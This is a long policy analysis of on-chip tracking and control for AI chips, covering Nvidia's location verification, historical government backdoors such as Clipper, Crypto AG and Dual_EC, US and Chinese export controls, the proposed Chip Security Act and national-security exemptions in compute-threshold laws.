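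On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, and that the company had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent this (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Engineers at Nvidia may have thought tracking practical for some time. Foster, a lawmaker, says the company's representatives told him so in private, while the industry association to which Nvidia belongs was publicly calling tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". He has nothing in writing to support this account, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review.

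Within a year, optional software for finding faulty chips became a source of evidence for government audits. Press reports had mentioned smuggling from the start, so the new use was unsurprising, and catching smugglers is a legitimate aim. But in August 2025 Nvidia had defended such software by saying it needed the user's consent, and foreign neoclouds no longer have a choice. The requirement does not apply to the American government's own data centres.

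### How a narrow check could grow

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 article in an Oxford journal of international affairs, Jai Vipra, then a fellow at a Brazilian law school, argues that such systems spread through function creep, the extension of a technology beyond its original purpose. For example, police forces may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects hardware controls to spread in the same way, until governments can monitor and shut down any computing they find inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with firms the government favours.

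Surveillance through AI chips would begin with data that officials have a good reason to collect. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that BIS has too few people to follow chips through a long chain of companies and countries. Automating the work therefore makes sense, but it produces records on every owner, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

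A government could then demand those records for some other investigation. BIS can already subpoena companies in export cases, and courts and security agencies have their own powers. If a government can also compel whoever holds the signing key, it can obtain firmware that collects more data. Companies may also share data without being compelled. In November, Nvidia announced a new vice president for global intelligence, who reports to Huang and whose team will deal with the intelligence agencies. Nvidia needs to talk to them about smuggling and has not said that it will share customers' data, but a customer in another country cannot know what the two sides exchange.

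Once the data exists, putting it to a new use takes little effort, and each new use may look reasonable. O'Gara and colleagues already propose one unrelated to safety. Some customers train AI on large numbers of connected Nvidia gaming chips, which are cheaper than its data-centre chips, even though the company's terms of service forbid this. Monitoring would let Nvidia catch them and keep charging more for data-centre chips. A tax authority could also use a register of expensive machines, as could police trying to trace a leak.

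The consequences would be worst in countries without independent courts. If American regulators could see what customers' chips were doing, other governments would ask for the same access, and manufacturers that wanted to sell in their countries would find it hard to refuse. A government with that access could see which universities and companies were running large AI systems. If it also issued the licences, it could shut down any of those systems without giving a reason.

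Vipra sees another danger if the controls fail. China and other countries might respond to them by building their own chips, free of American monitoring, while buyers of American chips would still be subject to it.

None of this is inevitable, and there is no known case of a government using tracking data from AI chips against a political opponent. Vipra treats hardware controls as more uniform than they are. The comparison with facial recognition fits a register of chip owners well, because officials could use the same records for a new purpose without technical changes. It fits a simple location check less well, because the check cannot start reporting on workloads unless someone rewrites the firmware. The change from voluntary to compulsory use has the best evidence, because it has now happened with Fleet Intelligence.

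### Safeguards when the state is the adversary

In an appendix on government surveillance and control, Petrie and colleagues concede that their device, the FlexHEG, could "in principle" make mass surveillance more efficient, but they think the danger is limited. One reason they give is that FlexHEGs would go into data-centre chips and not personal computers, so they would be of little use for controlling ordinary political activity. That reason is much weaker now that people discuss their health, work and politics with chatbots, which run on data-centre chips.

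Their other main reason is that a determined government could get similar results with simpler methods. It could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips, and order those companies to watch their customers. This is correct, and a government that wanted to read people's conversations would probably start with the cloud companies. But this approach would need the help of many firms, whose lawyers might contest the order and whose employees might leak it. It would also miss organisations that own their chips, whereas a firmware rule could reach all of them in a single update.

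A promise to send as little data as possible is most reliable when the hardware can't send more. A location check could come close to this, because the chip only has to sign a random number, and a manufacturer could build that function permanently into the circuits. A FlexHEG, however, is designed to run rules that haven't been written yet. Only its current firmware keeps its reports short, so a firmware update could make them longer.

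Local checking protects privacy, but it does not limit what the rules may forbid. A chip that blocked training on banned texts would fully enforce the censorship without having to report anyone. The owner's right to review outgoing data also protects less if the chip stops working after three months without an update. If new firmware required more information, the owner would have to agree or lose the use of the machine.

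Open designs are a strong protection against secret spying. Owners could compile the firmware from published source code, and researchers anywhere could search it for back doors. Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate secure processor partly because outsiders could audit it more easily than one built into a manufacturer's closed design. However, audits would not stop a government from spying openly under a published law. Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it, so Petrie and colleagues would add random inspections of the supply chain. Vipra doubts that other countries could ever be sure that the United States was not making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a secret back door.

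The appendix also proposes giving owners a permanent right to return any chip to a basic set of rules that only limits how many chips can work together. Later updates could not remove this right. It would protect a university with a small cluster, even from its own government, as long as the hardware worked as claimed, but not a company training a large model, because the company's cluster would exceed the limit. A government that wanted surveillance from the beginning could also insist on chips that don't offer this right.

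Petrie and colleagues also want legal or even constitutional limits on the rules, and an international process for approving updates. These safeguards depend on courts and foreign signatories being willing to refuse a government. CSET's plan for location checks also depends on an institution, a third party that would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. But BIS would certify the operator and could presumably withdraw the certificate. If the operator were an American company, an American court could also order it to hand over its records.

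## What happened when governments had access built into equipment

Governments arranged access to telephones, cipher machines and network equipment long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. Researchers, journalists and official inquiries have documented five cases well enough to tell who used the access and who else obtained it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls so well that the police could not tap them. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that gave investigators a way in, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is an insider's account by Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when this happened. The government promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. It could also offer easier exports, because American law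 classed encryption as a munition and companies normally needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The White House announced the NSA's chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit secret, the unit key. The government split its copy of the unit key into two parts, each as long as the key, and gave them to two "escrow agents". Combining the parts bit by bit produced the key, but one part alone revealed nothing about it. Attorney General Janet Reno chose an office of the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, as the agents. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would ask them for keys.

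When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a new secret session key for that call. Each then sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. The field held the sender's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the sender's unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted all of this with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared. An investigator would record the call, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. Once the investigator proved legal authority, the escrow agents would hand over their two parts of the unit key. The investigator could then decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

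The unit key never changed, so it could still decrypt that phone's calls after the court order expired. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that some commenters wanted a way to enforce the end of a wiretap. NIST replied that procedures for protecting the keys were outside the scope of the rule. Nearly all of the 298 comments from companies and individuals opposed the standard.

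The scheme worked only if users sent the access field, so a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key and could not check most of the field, so it relied on a 16-bit checksum. A checksum of that length has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 tries.

Blaze showed this in 1994 on a card the NSA had given him, which contained a close relative of the Clipper chip. A computer could feed the chip random fields until one passed, and the user could then send that field instead of the real one. The chip at the other end would accept it, but an investigator would get nothing useful from it. Finding such a field took about 42 minutes on average, according to Blaze's paper that year, which is too long to wait before a phone call but practical for encrypting e-mail.

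In June, NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that police could still tap lawfully. NIST was right that the communications were secure, because Blaze had not broken the encryption. His method let users avoid government wiretaps but gave nobody else access to their calls. NVIDIA left out this distinction when it cited the Clipper chip as a warning against kill switches. Modern digital signatures prevent this particular bypass, because guessing a valid signature at random is practically impossible.

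The government did not require its agencies to use Clipper for secret communications. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) applied only to unclassified data, and even there its use was voluntary. Agencies that already had encryption devices for classified data could use them for unclassified messages too, so a department with many secrets could stay out of the escrow system. A database of everyone's keys would attract foreign spies, which would have given both the department and the public a good reason to avoid escrow.

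AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip, and the government had given up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a longer checksum, because it needed special hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. So few people adopted Clipper that it offers almost no evidence of how officials would have used the keys.

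### Crypto AG

More than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, to protect their diplomatic and military messages. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued alone until 2018. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, drew on internal histories from both agencies, and officials did not dispute their authenticity.

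In 1967 Crypto AG began selling an electronic machine that the NSA had designed. It scrambled messages with a stream of characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. This could cut the time needed to decode a message from months to seconds. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG's machines. The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else.

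The owners did not always agree on which countries were friendly. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), a history based on Dutch intelligence sources, describes a dispute over whether to sell weakened machines to Turkey, a NATO ally. Germany wanted to protect Turkey's interests, and it could not reach an agreement with the Americans. The Americans then went to Philips, the Dutch electronics company, which made a weakened version of one of its own machines for Turkey.

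Other countries learned of the weaknesses. West Germany shared the algorithms with Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France. During the Falklands War in 1982, a Dutch specialist travelled to Britain to explain how Argentina's machines worked. Swiss intelligence learned the secret in 1993 and started collecting technical details so it could read the messages too, later with American consent.

Swiss politicians found out later. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, no defence minister before the one in office in 2019 had learned of the operation. The delegation had looked into cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but the ministry did not mention Crypto AG. The delegation believes that the company never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The authorities could check the machines and influence their design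 because the company developed and built them in Switzerland.

### Dual_EC and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number, s. At each step it takes its output from s × Q and its next internal number from s × P.

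If whoever chose the points made P equal to d × Q and kept d secret, they could recover s × Q from one output and multiply it by d. Since d × s × Q equals s × P, the result gives the next internal number and everything the generator will produce after it. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly. Nobody else can practically work out d from P and Q.

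Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a weakness in Dual_EC in 2007. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC.

By that time somebody else had exploited the design. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder changed that Q in Juniper's source code, and Juniper shipped the altered software to customers until it discovered the change in December 2015. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that anyone who knew the matching d could decrypt private network traffic through the firewalls. Juniper did not say how many customers this affected. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's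 investigation blamed a Chinese hacking group.

Dual_EC already had room for a hidden key, so the intruder only had to put in a new one and did not have to steal anything from the NSA. An AI chip that kept a regulator's public key in rewritable memory would be open to the same substitution. If the key were in permanent memory, an attacker would have to swap it before the chip left the factory.

### Wiretaps in Greece and the United States

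Telephone exchanges contain functions that let the police listen to a customer's calls. Vodafone Greece had received these functions in a software upgrade to its Ericsson exchanges, but it had not bought the separate program that manages wiretaps and logs them. In 2004 intruders installed hidden software that operated the tapping functions directly, which left no log of the taps. Until March 2005 the software copied the calls of more than 100 people to prepaid phones in Athens, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation and explains that it was discovered because an update to the hidden software stopped some text messages from arriving.

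Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former official at the American embassy. The journalist James Bamford reported that year that American intelligence had set up surveillance for the 2004 Athens Olympics with Greek consent and kept it going afterwards. No court has tested that account.

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said hackers working for China had copied information covered by such court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers are known as Salt Typhoon, and Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links them to China's Ministry of State Security.

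Estimates of the group's reach have grown. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine large American phone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and says the hackers targeted Donald Trump's phone during his presidential campaign. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies, including Viasat, Charter and Windstream. T-Mobile largely escaped because its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised machine in a data centre and cut its cable.

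The hackers may still be active. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States, despite earlier crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This does not prove the company helped the hackers.

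Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against built-in access than people often assume, because the hackers also took ordinary call records, which phone companies would keep without any wiretap law, and general weaknesses in the networks made their work easier. A report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years despite pressure from members of Congress to release it. The wiretap systems did make the break-in worse, because they put a list of the government's targets within the hackers' reach.

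### Who used the access, and who avoided it

Crypto AG is the only case with proof that the states behind the access exploited it for years. Some people would not call this abuse, because intelligence agencies exist to spy on foreign governments. But the agencies also deceived the company's own employees, including a salesman arrested by Iran in 1992 who did not know he was selling rigged machines. For Dual_EC, there is strong evidence that the NSA planted the weakness but no public proof that the agency used it.

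Outsiders took over the built-in access at Juniper, in Greece and in the United States. In the two telephone cases, Greece and the United States, they used it against officials of the state that had wanted wiretaps. Ministers and presidential candidates make calls over the same networks as everyone else, so their governments could not easily exempt them from the access.

States exempted themselves from built-in access when they could. The US government did not use Clipper for classified messages, and the owners of Crypto AG kept secure machines for friendly governments. The NSA's HAP setting for Intel's chips fits this pattern, although it did not open access to anyone else's computer.

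Evidence that outsiders can take over access built into equipment strengthens a defence ministry's case for buying chips without such access. Exempting the ministry for that reason would be sensible security policy, but it would also put the ministry's AI projects beyond the reach of the hardware controls.

Five well-known scandals are not a fair sample. Phone companies in many countries run wiretap systems, mostly without any known break-in. But Crypto AG's secret lasted about half a century, so the absence of a scandal is not good evidence that nothing is wrong.

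### How AI chip controls differ

Clipper and Crypto AG gave states access to the content of messages. A location check on a data-centre chip does not decrypt messages. A hacker who broke into the server that runs the checks would learn only where the chips were and perhaps who owned them, which could help a thief or a foreign military planner. Devices that inspect a chip's work are much closer to Clipper and Crypto AG.

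Whoever took over issuing chip licences could stop the chips from working, whereas the weakened ciphers, escrowed keys and wiretap functions in the older cases only helped people intercept communications. Licensing would also be harder for customers to avoid than Clipper, because a company that disliked Clipper could use encryption software instead, but no software can replace the chips in an AI data centre.

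FlexHEG would also be more open than Clipper or Crypto AG's machines, because the proposal would let outsiders audit the design. The US government kept Clipper's cipher secret, partly to stop anyone from building compatible devices without the escrow feature, and Crypto AG's customers didn't know that their machines were weak. But an audit helps only if somebody acts on the findings. Dual_EC's formula and both its points were public, and researchers explained the danger about a year after NIST published the standard. NIST took another six years to advise against using it.

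## Whom export controls on AI chips bind

Export controls have been enforced for longer than any other hardware rule for AI, and they explicitly name foreign armed forces and intelligence services. American agencies can buy any number of AI chips at home without coming under the rules, and a standing exception covers most of what they might ship abroad.

### How a chip comes under control

The US Export Administration Regulations give each type of controlled goods a number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them are 4A090. A chip falls into this class mainly because of its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100, or the later H200, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score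 of roughly 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. A further test, based on performance per square millimetre, catches some chips with lower scores.

Exporters need a licence from BIS to send these chips to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and to a longer list of countries that includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. They also need one to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its data centre in Malaysia. These requirements apply whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips.

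Other rules depend on who the buyer is. An exporter who knows that goods are going to a "military end user" in China, Russia or a few other countries needs a licence even for some items that a civilian there could buy freely. The term covers armed forces, national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone whose work supports military uses. A stricter rule covers "military-intelligence end users", the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of those countries' armed forces. It applies to everything subject to US export law, including ordinary office computers, and bars American people and companies from helping those bodies without a licence, even when no goods cross a border.

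BIS shares each application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can recommend approval or refusal. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the president. A published policy often settles the result in advance. An application under a "presumption of denial" will almost certainly be refused, while one under "case-by-case" review has a real chance. Through this process the Pentagon has a say in whether other armed forces get American chips, but no office reviews the Pentagon's own purchases this way.

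### American agencies at home and abroad

Under US law, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside it. Export law therefore does not apply if the NSA buys 10,000 chips for its data centre in Utah, or rents computing from an American cloud company with data centres in Virginia. This gap matters more than any exception in the regulations, because American agencies have little reason to put their main AI computing abroad.

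For shipments abroad, licence exception GOV in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* lets a US agency send or receive controlled goods without a licence if they are "solely for its official use". The definition of an agency includes "all civilian and military departments, branches, missions" and government-owned corporations. It does not name the CIA or the NSA, but both plainly fall within it.

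GOV also covers exporters outside the agencies. A company with an agency contract can ship goods to an American recipient abroad for that agency's use. The Defense and Energy Departments can authorise an export with a written request. A paragraph specific to microelectronics lets a contractor export chips whenever its contract with an agency provides for it, without requiring the recipient to be American.

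BIS has closed most licence exceptions for advanced AI chips going to the countries on its lists, or to companies headquartered in embargoed countries. Section 740.2 sets out the few that remain. They include only paragraph (b) of licence exception GOV, which covers US agencies. Paragraph (c), which covers allied governments and those of Singapore and Taiwan, is not available for these shipments. As the regulations stood in December 2025, an American base in the United Arab Emirates could receive AI chips under GOV, but a French base there could not. The restriction makes little difference inside the allied countries, because section 740.2 does not list them.

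Some American sanctions laws explicitly exempt intelligence activities. Licence Exception GOV has no such clause and hardly needs one, because spying is part of an intelligence agency's official work. The closest provision in Part 740 rules out licence exceptions for devices used mainly to intercept communications secretly, unless the devices are going to a US agency for official use. A manufacturer therefore has to apply for a licence for each foreign customer, but the CIA can send the devices to its own stations without one.

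The exception does not authorise an export that another statute prohibits, and nobody can use it to supply the military, police or intelligence services of countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Contractors who export on an agency's behalf have to file an electronic record naming the exception, but the record goes into a government database that the public cannot search. BIS can also suspend any licence exception without notice and stop a shipment at any stage. On paper, the Commerce Department could therefore halt a delivery to the CIA, but the president could overrule it the same day.

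### What the Chip Security Act would track

Congress may soon add chip tracking to these rules. On 8 December 2026 Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it contains three chip measures, including new duties for businesses to track their chips. On 9 December the bill still needed votes in the House and the Senate and the president's signature.

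*美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, describes the chip clauses in more detail. Data-centre AI chips sold abroad would need a security mechanism that can detect whether they have been diverted. The article notes that this requirement could cover the Nvidia chips that South Korean companies buy. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to send chips above a certain performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. For less powerful controlled chips, it would have to show Congress the application and the draft licence at least 15 days before approving a sale.

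The tracking scheme is the Chip Security Act. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, Commerce would have to require, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the country or changes hands abroad. The mechanism could be a location check based on signal delay, on-site audits, regular confirmation from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or any other method that gave Commerce "significant confidence". The December bill may differ in its details.

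A committee version of the Chip Security Act from March called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required only what Commerce itself recommended, so the department would largely decide how demanding the law was. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audit visits, which need not be surprise visits, and that a smuggler with notice can move the evidence.

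The June amendment states that it should not be read as directing Commerce to apply its rules to chips in the United States, or to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip can work. Commerce therefore could not cite the act as an order to require kill switches, but the act does not forbid them. Chips in the United States have firmer protection because the main duty covers only chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so Commerce would need another law to track chips in a data centre in Virginia.

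Chip owners abroad would have less protection. Commerce would report on stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, two years after enactment and in each of the next three years. It could then require these mechanisms on new exports, which could introduce something close to an off switch. However, the amendment tells Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing these requirements.

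The amendment contains no exemption for the US government, so chips shipped to an American base in Germany would need a security mechanism like any others. But Commerce could set requirements that "vary by geographical region and by party", so it could demand location checks from a cloud company in Malaysia and accept a signed statement from the Pentagon. The Pentagon might be able to provide its own confirmation, because the amendment allows it from any entity that Commerce considers reliable.

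An agency that wanted to keep its chips out of the system would find this clause more useful than the waiver, because Commerce could set a lighter rule for one party without making the findings a waiver requires. To waive a requirement, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

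The amendment would also let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chip. If the British or South Korean defence ministry bought Nvidia chips, Commerce could record where they were and who used them, unless it wrote a lighter rule for allies. It could then estimate how much AI computing an allied army had. The ally would learn nothing about the Pentagon in return, because the register would not include chips that stayed in the United States.

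### Challenging the use of the register

The Chip Security Act would borrow two provisions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export statute. Both would make it hard for a European newspaper group, for example, to check a suspicion that American intelligence officers had looked up its chips in the register.

Section 1761(h) exempts licence applications and related information from freedom-of-information requests unless Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Exporters have a good reason to want this, since competitors could otherwise read their customer lists. The newspaper group, however, would have no right to find out who had seen its entry. The section is much less strict about sharing within the government. It directs agencies to share what they learn with each other when it is relevant to enforcing export law, and it does not require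 Commerce to notify the people concerned.

Section 1762 exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue a federal agency for acting unreasonably. It also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change rules without asking for public comments. BIS relied on it to issue, without a comment period, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made some chip sales to China possible. The June amendment would require Commerce to publish proposed tracking rules and consult the public, so people could object while Commerce was drafting them. They still could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act over how Commerce later used the register.

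A challenger could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or gone far outside the powers Congress gave it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the argument about powers after Commerce put it on a trade blacklist in 2020 over allegations of forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington found that the company was unlikely to succeed. The constitutional argument would be even harder for most owners in the register, because their chips would be abroad and most of them would be foreign. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. An American company with a data centre in Ireland would be in a better position to make that argument.

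Congress has more access than the courts or the public, because the confidentiality provision does not let Commerce withhold information from the committees responsible for export control. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the 2018 statute to publish details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). A chair could in principle expose misuse of the register in the same way, but Mast was pursuing companies over sales to China, which carries less political risk than accusing American spies. The June amendment would send Commerce's reports to three committees that deal with banking, commerce and foreign affairs, but not to the intelligence committees, which would be better placed to ask whether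 the NSA had searched the register.

### The non-military condition for H200 sales

The January 2026 rule was meant to let Chinese companies buy some American chips while keeping them from the Chinese armed forces. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips, which score above 30,000, do not. Total sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its total sales to American customers.

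The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and that no military user will have remote access to them. It must also explain how the buyer will screen its customers, and list any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may give military users remote access to models trained on the chips. They also may not pass a trained model to anyone the applicant did not disclose in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

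The checks on the chips' performance are stronger than the checks on their military use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before a shipment leaves the United States, but it tests only their performance. The promise about military use depends on the exporter's word and the Chinese buyer's screening. BIS states that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification by any methods it thinks appropriate, but its staff cannot inspect a Chinese army data centre. The buyer may also be unable to keep its promise, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A cloud company might therefore have no lawful way to refuse an intelligence service.

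The conditions on trained models also have a gap, because they apply only where the buyer rents out computing. A Chinese company could train a model on its own H200s and publish it for anyone to download. The army could then use the model without ever having access to the H200s. Many of China's best models are already free to download.

### What is known about Chinese military use

Public purchasing records show that Chinese military bodies have sought American chips and obtained some. In 2022, CSET researchers reported finding 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, before the main export restrictions. In January 2024, Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began, mostly a few at a time.

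Such numbers are far too small for training a large model. They are evidence that some chips get past the controls, but not that the army has built large AI systems on American hardware. The records probably understate the total, since an army buying thousands of smuggled chips would be unlikely to do so publicly.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. His argument makes sense for equipment that has to work during a war, but it is less convincing for training, because a model trained on American chips can later run on other hardware. Congress evidently wants better information, since Huizenga's amendment would require the Pentagon to report every year on how one branch, the People's Liberation Army Rocket Force, uses AI and exploits its access to American and allied chip technology.

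An army can also rely on a civilian company. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was supporting the country's military and intelligence operations. If so, a rule that distinguishes military buyers from civilian ones would cover DeepSeek only if American officials knew about the work and treated the company as a military end user.

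### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

For years BIS treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. So a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if it could not have bought the same chips for use in China. The rules still barred American cloud companies from knowingly helping Chinese military-intelligence bodies, but foreign cloud companies had more freedom.

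The export rule of November 2026 closed part of this gap, but it does not cover computing below its threshold. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, which would take about 52 days to perform 10^24 operations at the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume. That is around three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It is too little to produce a leading model today, but plenty for a system that searches satellite images for ships. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, and each exporter might honestly know of only a small share.

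Smuggling avoids all of these conditions. On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). Shao allegedly acted on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore (AP, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Prosecutors charged three executives in all, and the case adds to earlier allegations about Super Micro computers (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

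No court has tested the charges. Shepardson and Freifeld report that American officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Even if both allegations are true, they would not prove that the servers went to an army or a spy agency, because diverting them to China without a licence is a crime whoever uses them. They would show why a non-military condition does little against smuggling, since a smuggler never applies for the licence that contains it.

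The United States can imprison an exporter, fine a manufacturer or cut off a cloud company, but it has no comparable way to punish the Chinese army for switching on a smuggled server. It can make chips scarcer and more expensive for the army to obtain. A ban on sales to all of China does that better than a condition on each buyer, because nobody has to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would impose such a ban on Blackwell chips for 18 months.

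Even a ban that worked perfectly would limit only how many American chips the army could get. The army could still use the chips it already had, or Chinese ones from Huawei, for surveillance, cyberattacks or anything else it chose.

### China's own export controls

China's 2020 export control law is structured much like the American one. It covers goods that leave the country or go to foreign organisations and individuals, so it doesn't apply when the Chinese army buys chips from Huawei. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users.

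The Pentagon therefore faces a hardware control that names it, though a foreign government wrote the rule and applies it to suppliers in China. Like the American rules on Chinese military users, it can deprive an army of materials and components, but it doesn't let anyone inspect what that army does with its computers.

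## National security exemptions in laws that use compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies to training itself, so a law that uses one could cover an army or intelligence agency that trains a model in its own country on lawfully bought chips. Export controls, by contrast, apply when chips cross a border or reach a foreign buyer.

Governments own computers powerful enough to train models that exceed the thresholds. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with nearly the same peak speed as an H100. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, it could perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in about nine days. It would reach 10^26, the usual American threshold, in just under three months. The US government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and no public record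 shows that anyone has used it to train a model with that much compute.

### The EU AI Act

The provider of a general-purpose model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, reduce risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

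The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model. But the duties for models begin only when the provider places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An intelligence agency that trained a model with 10^26 operations and used it only internally would therefore have no duties to the Commission, even if the act had no national security exemption.

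The exemption is in Article 2(3). According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Both provisions apply whatever type of entity does the work, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as the ministry it works for.

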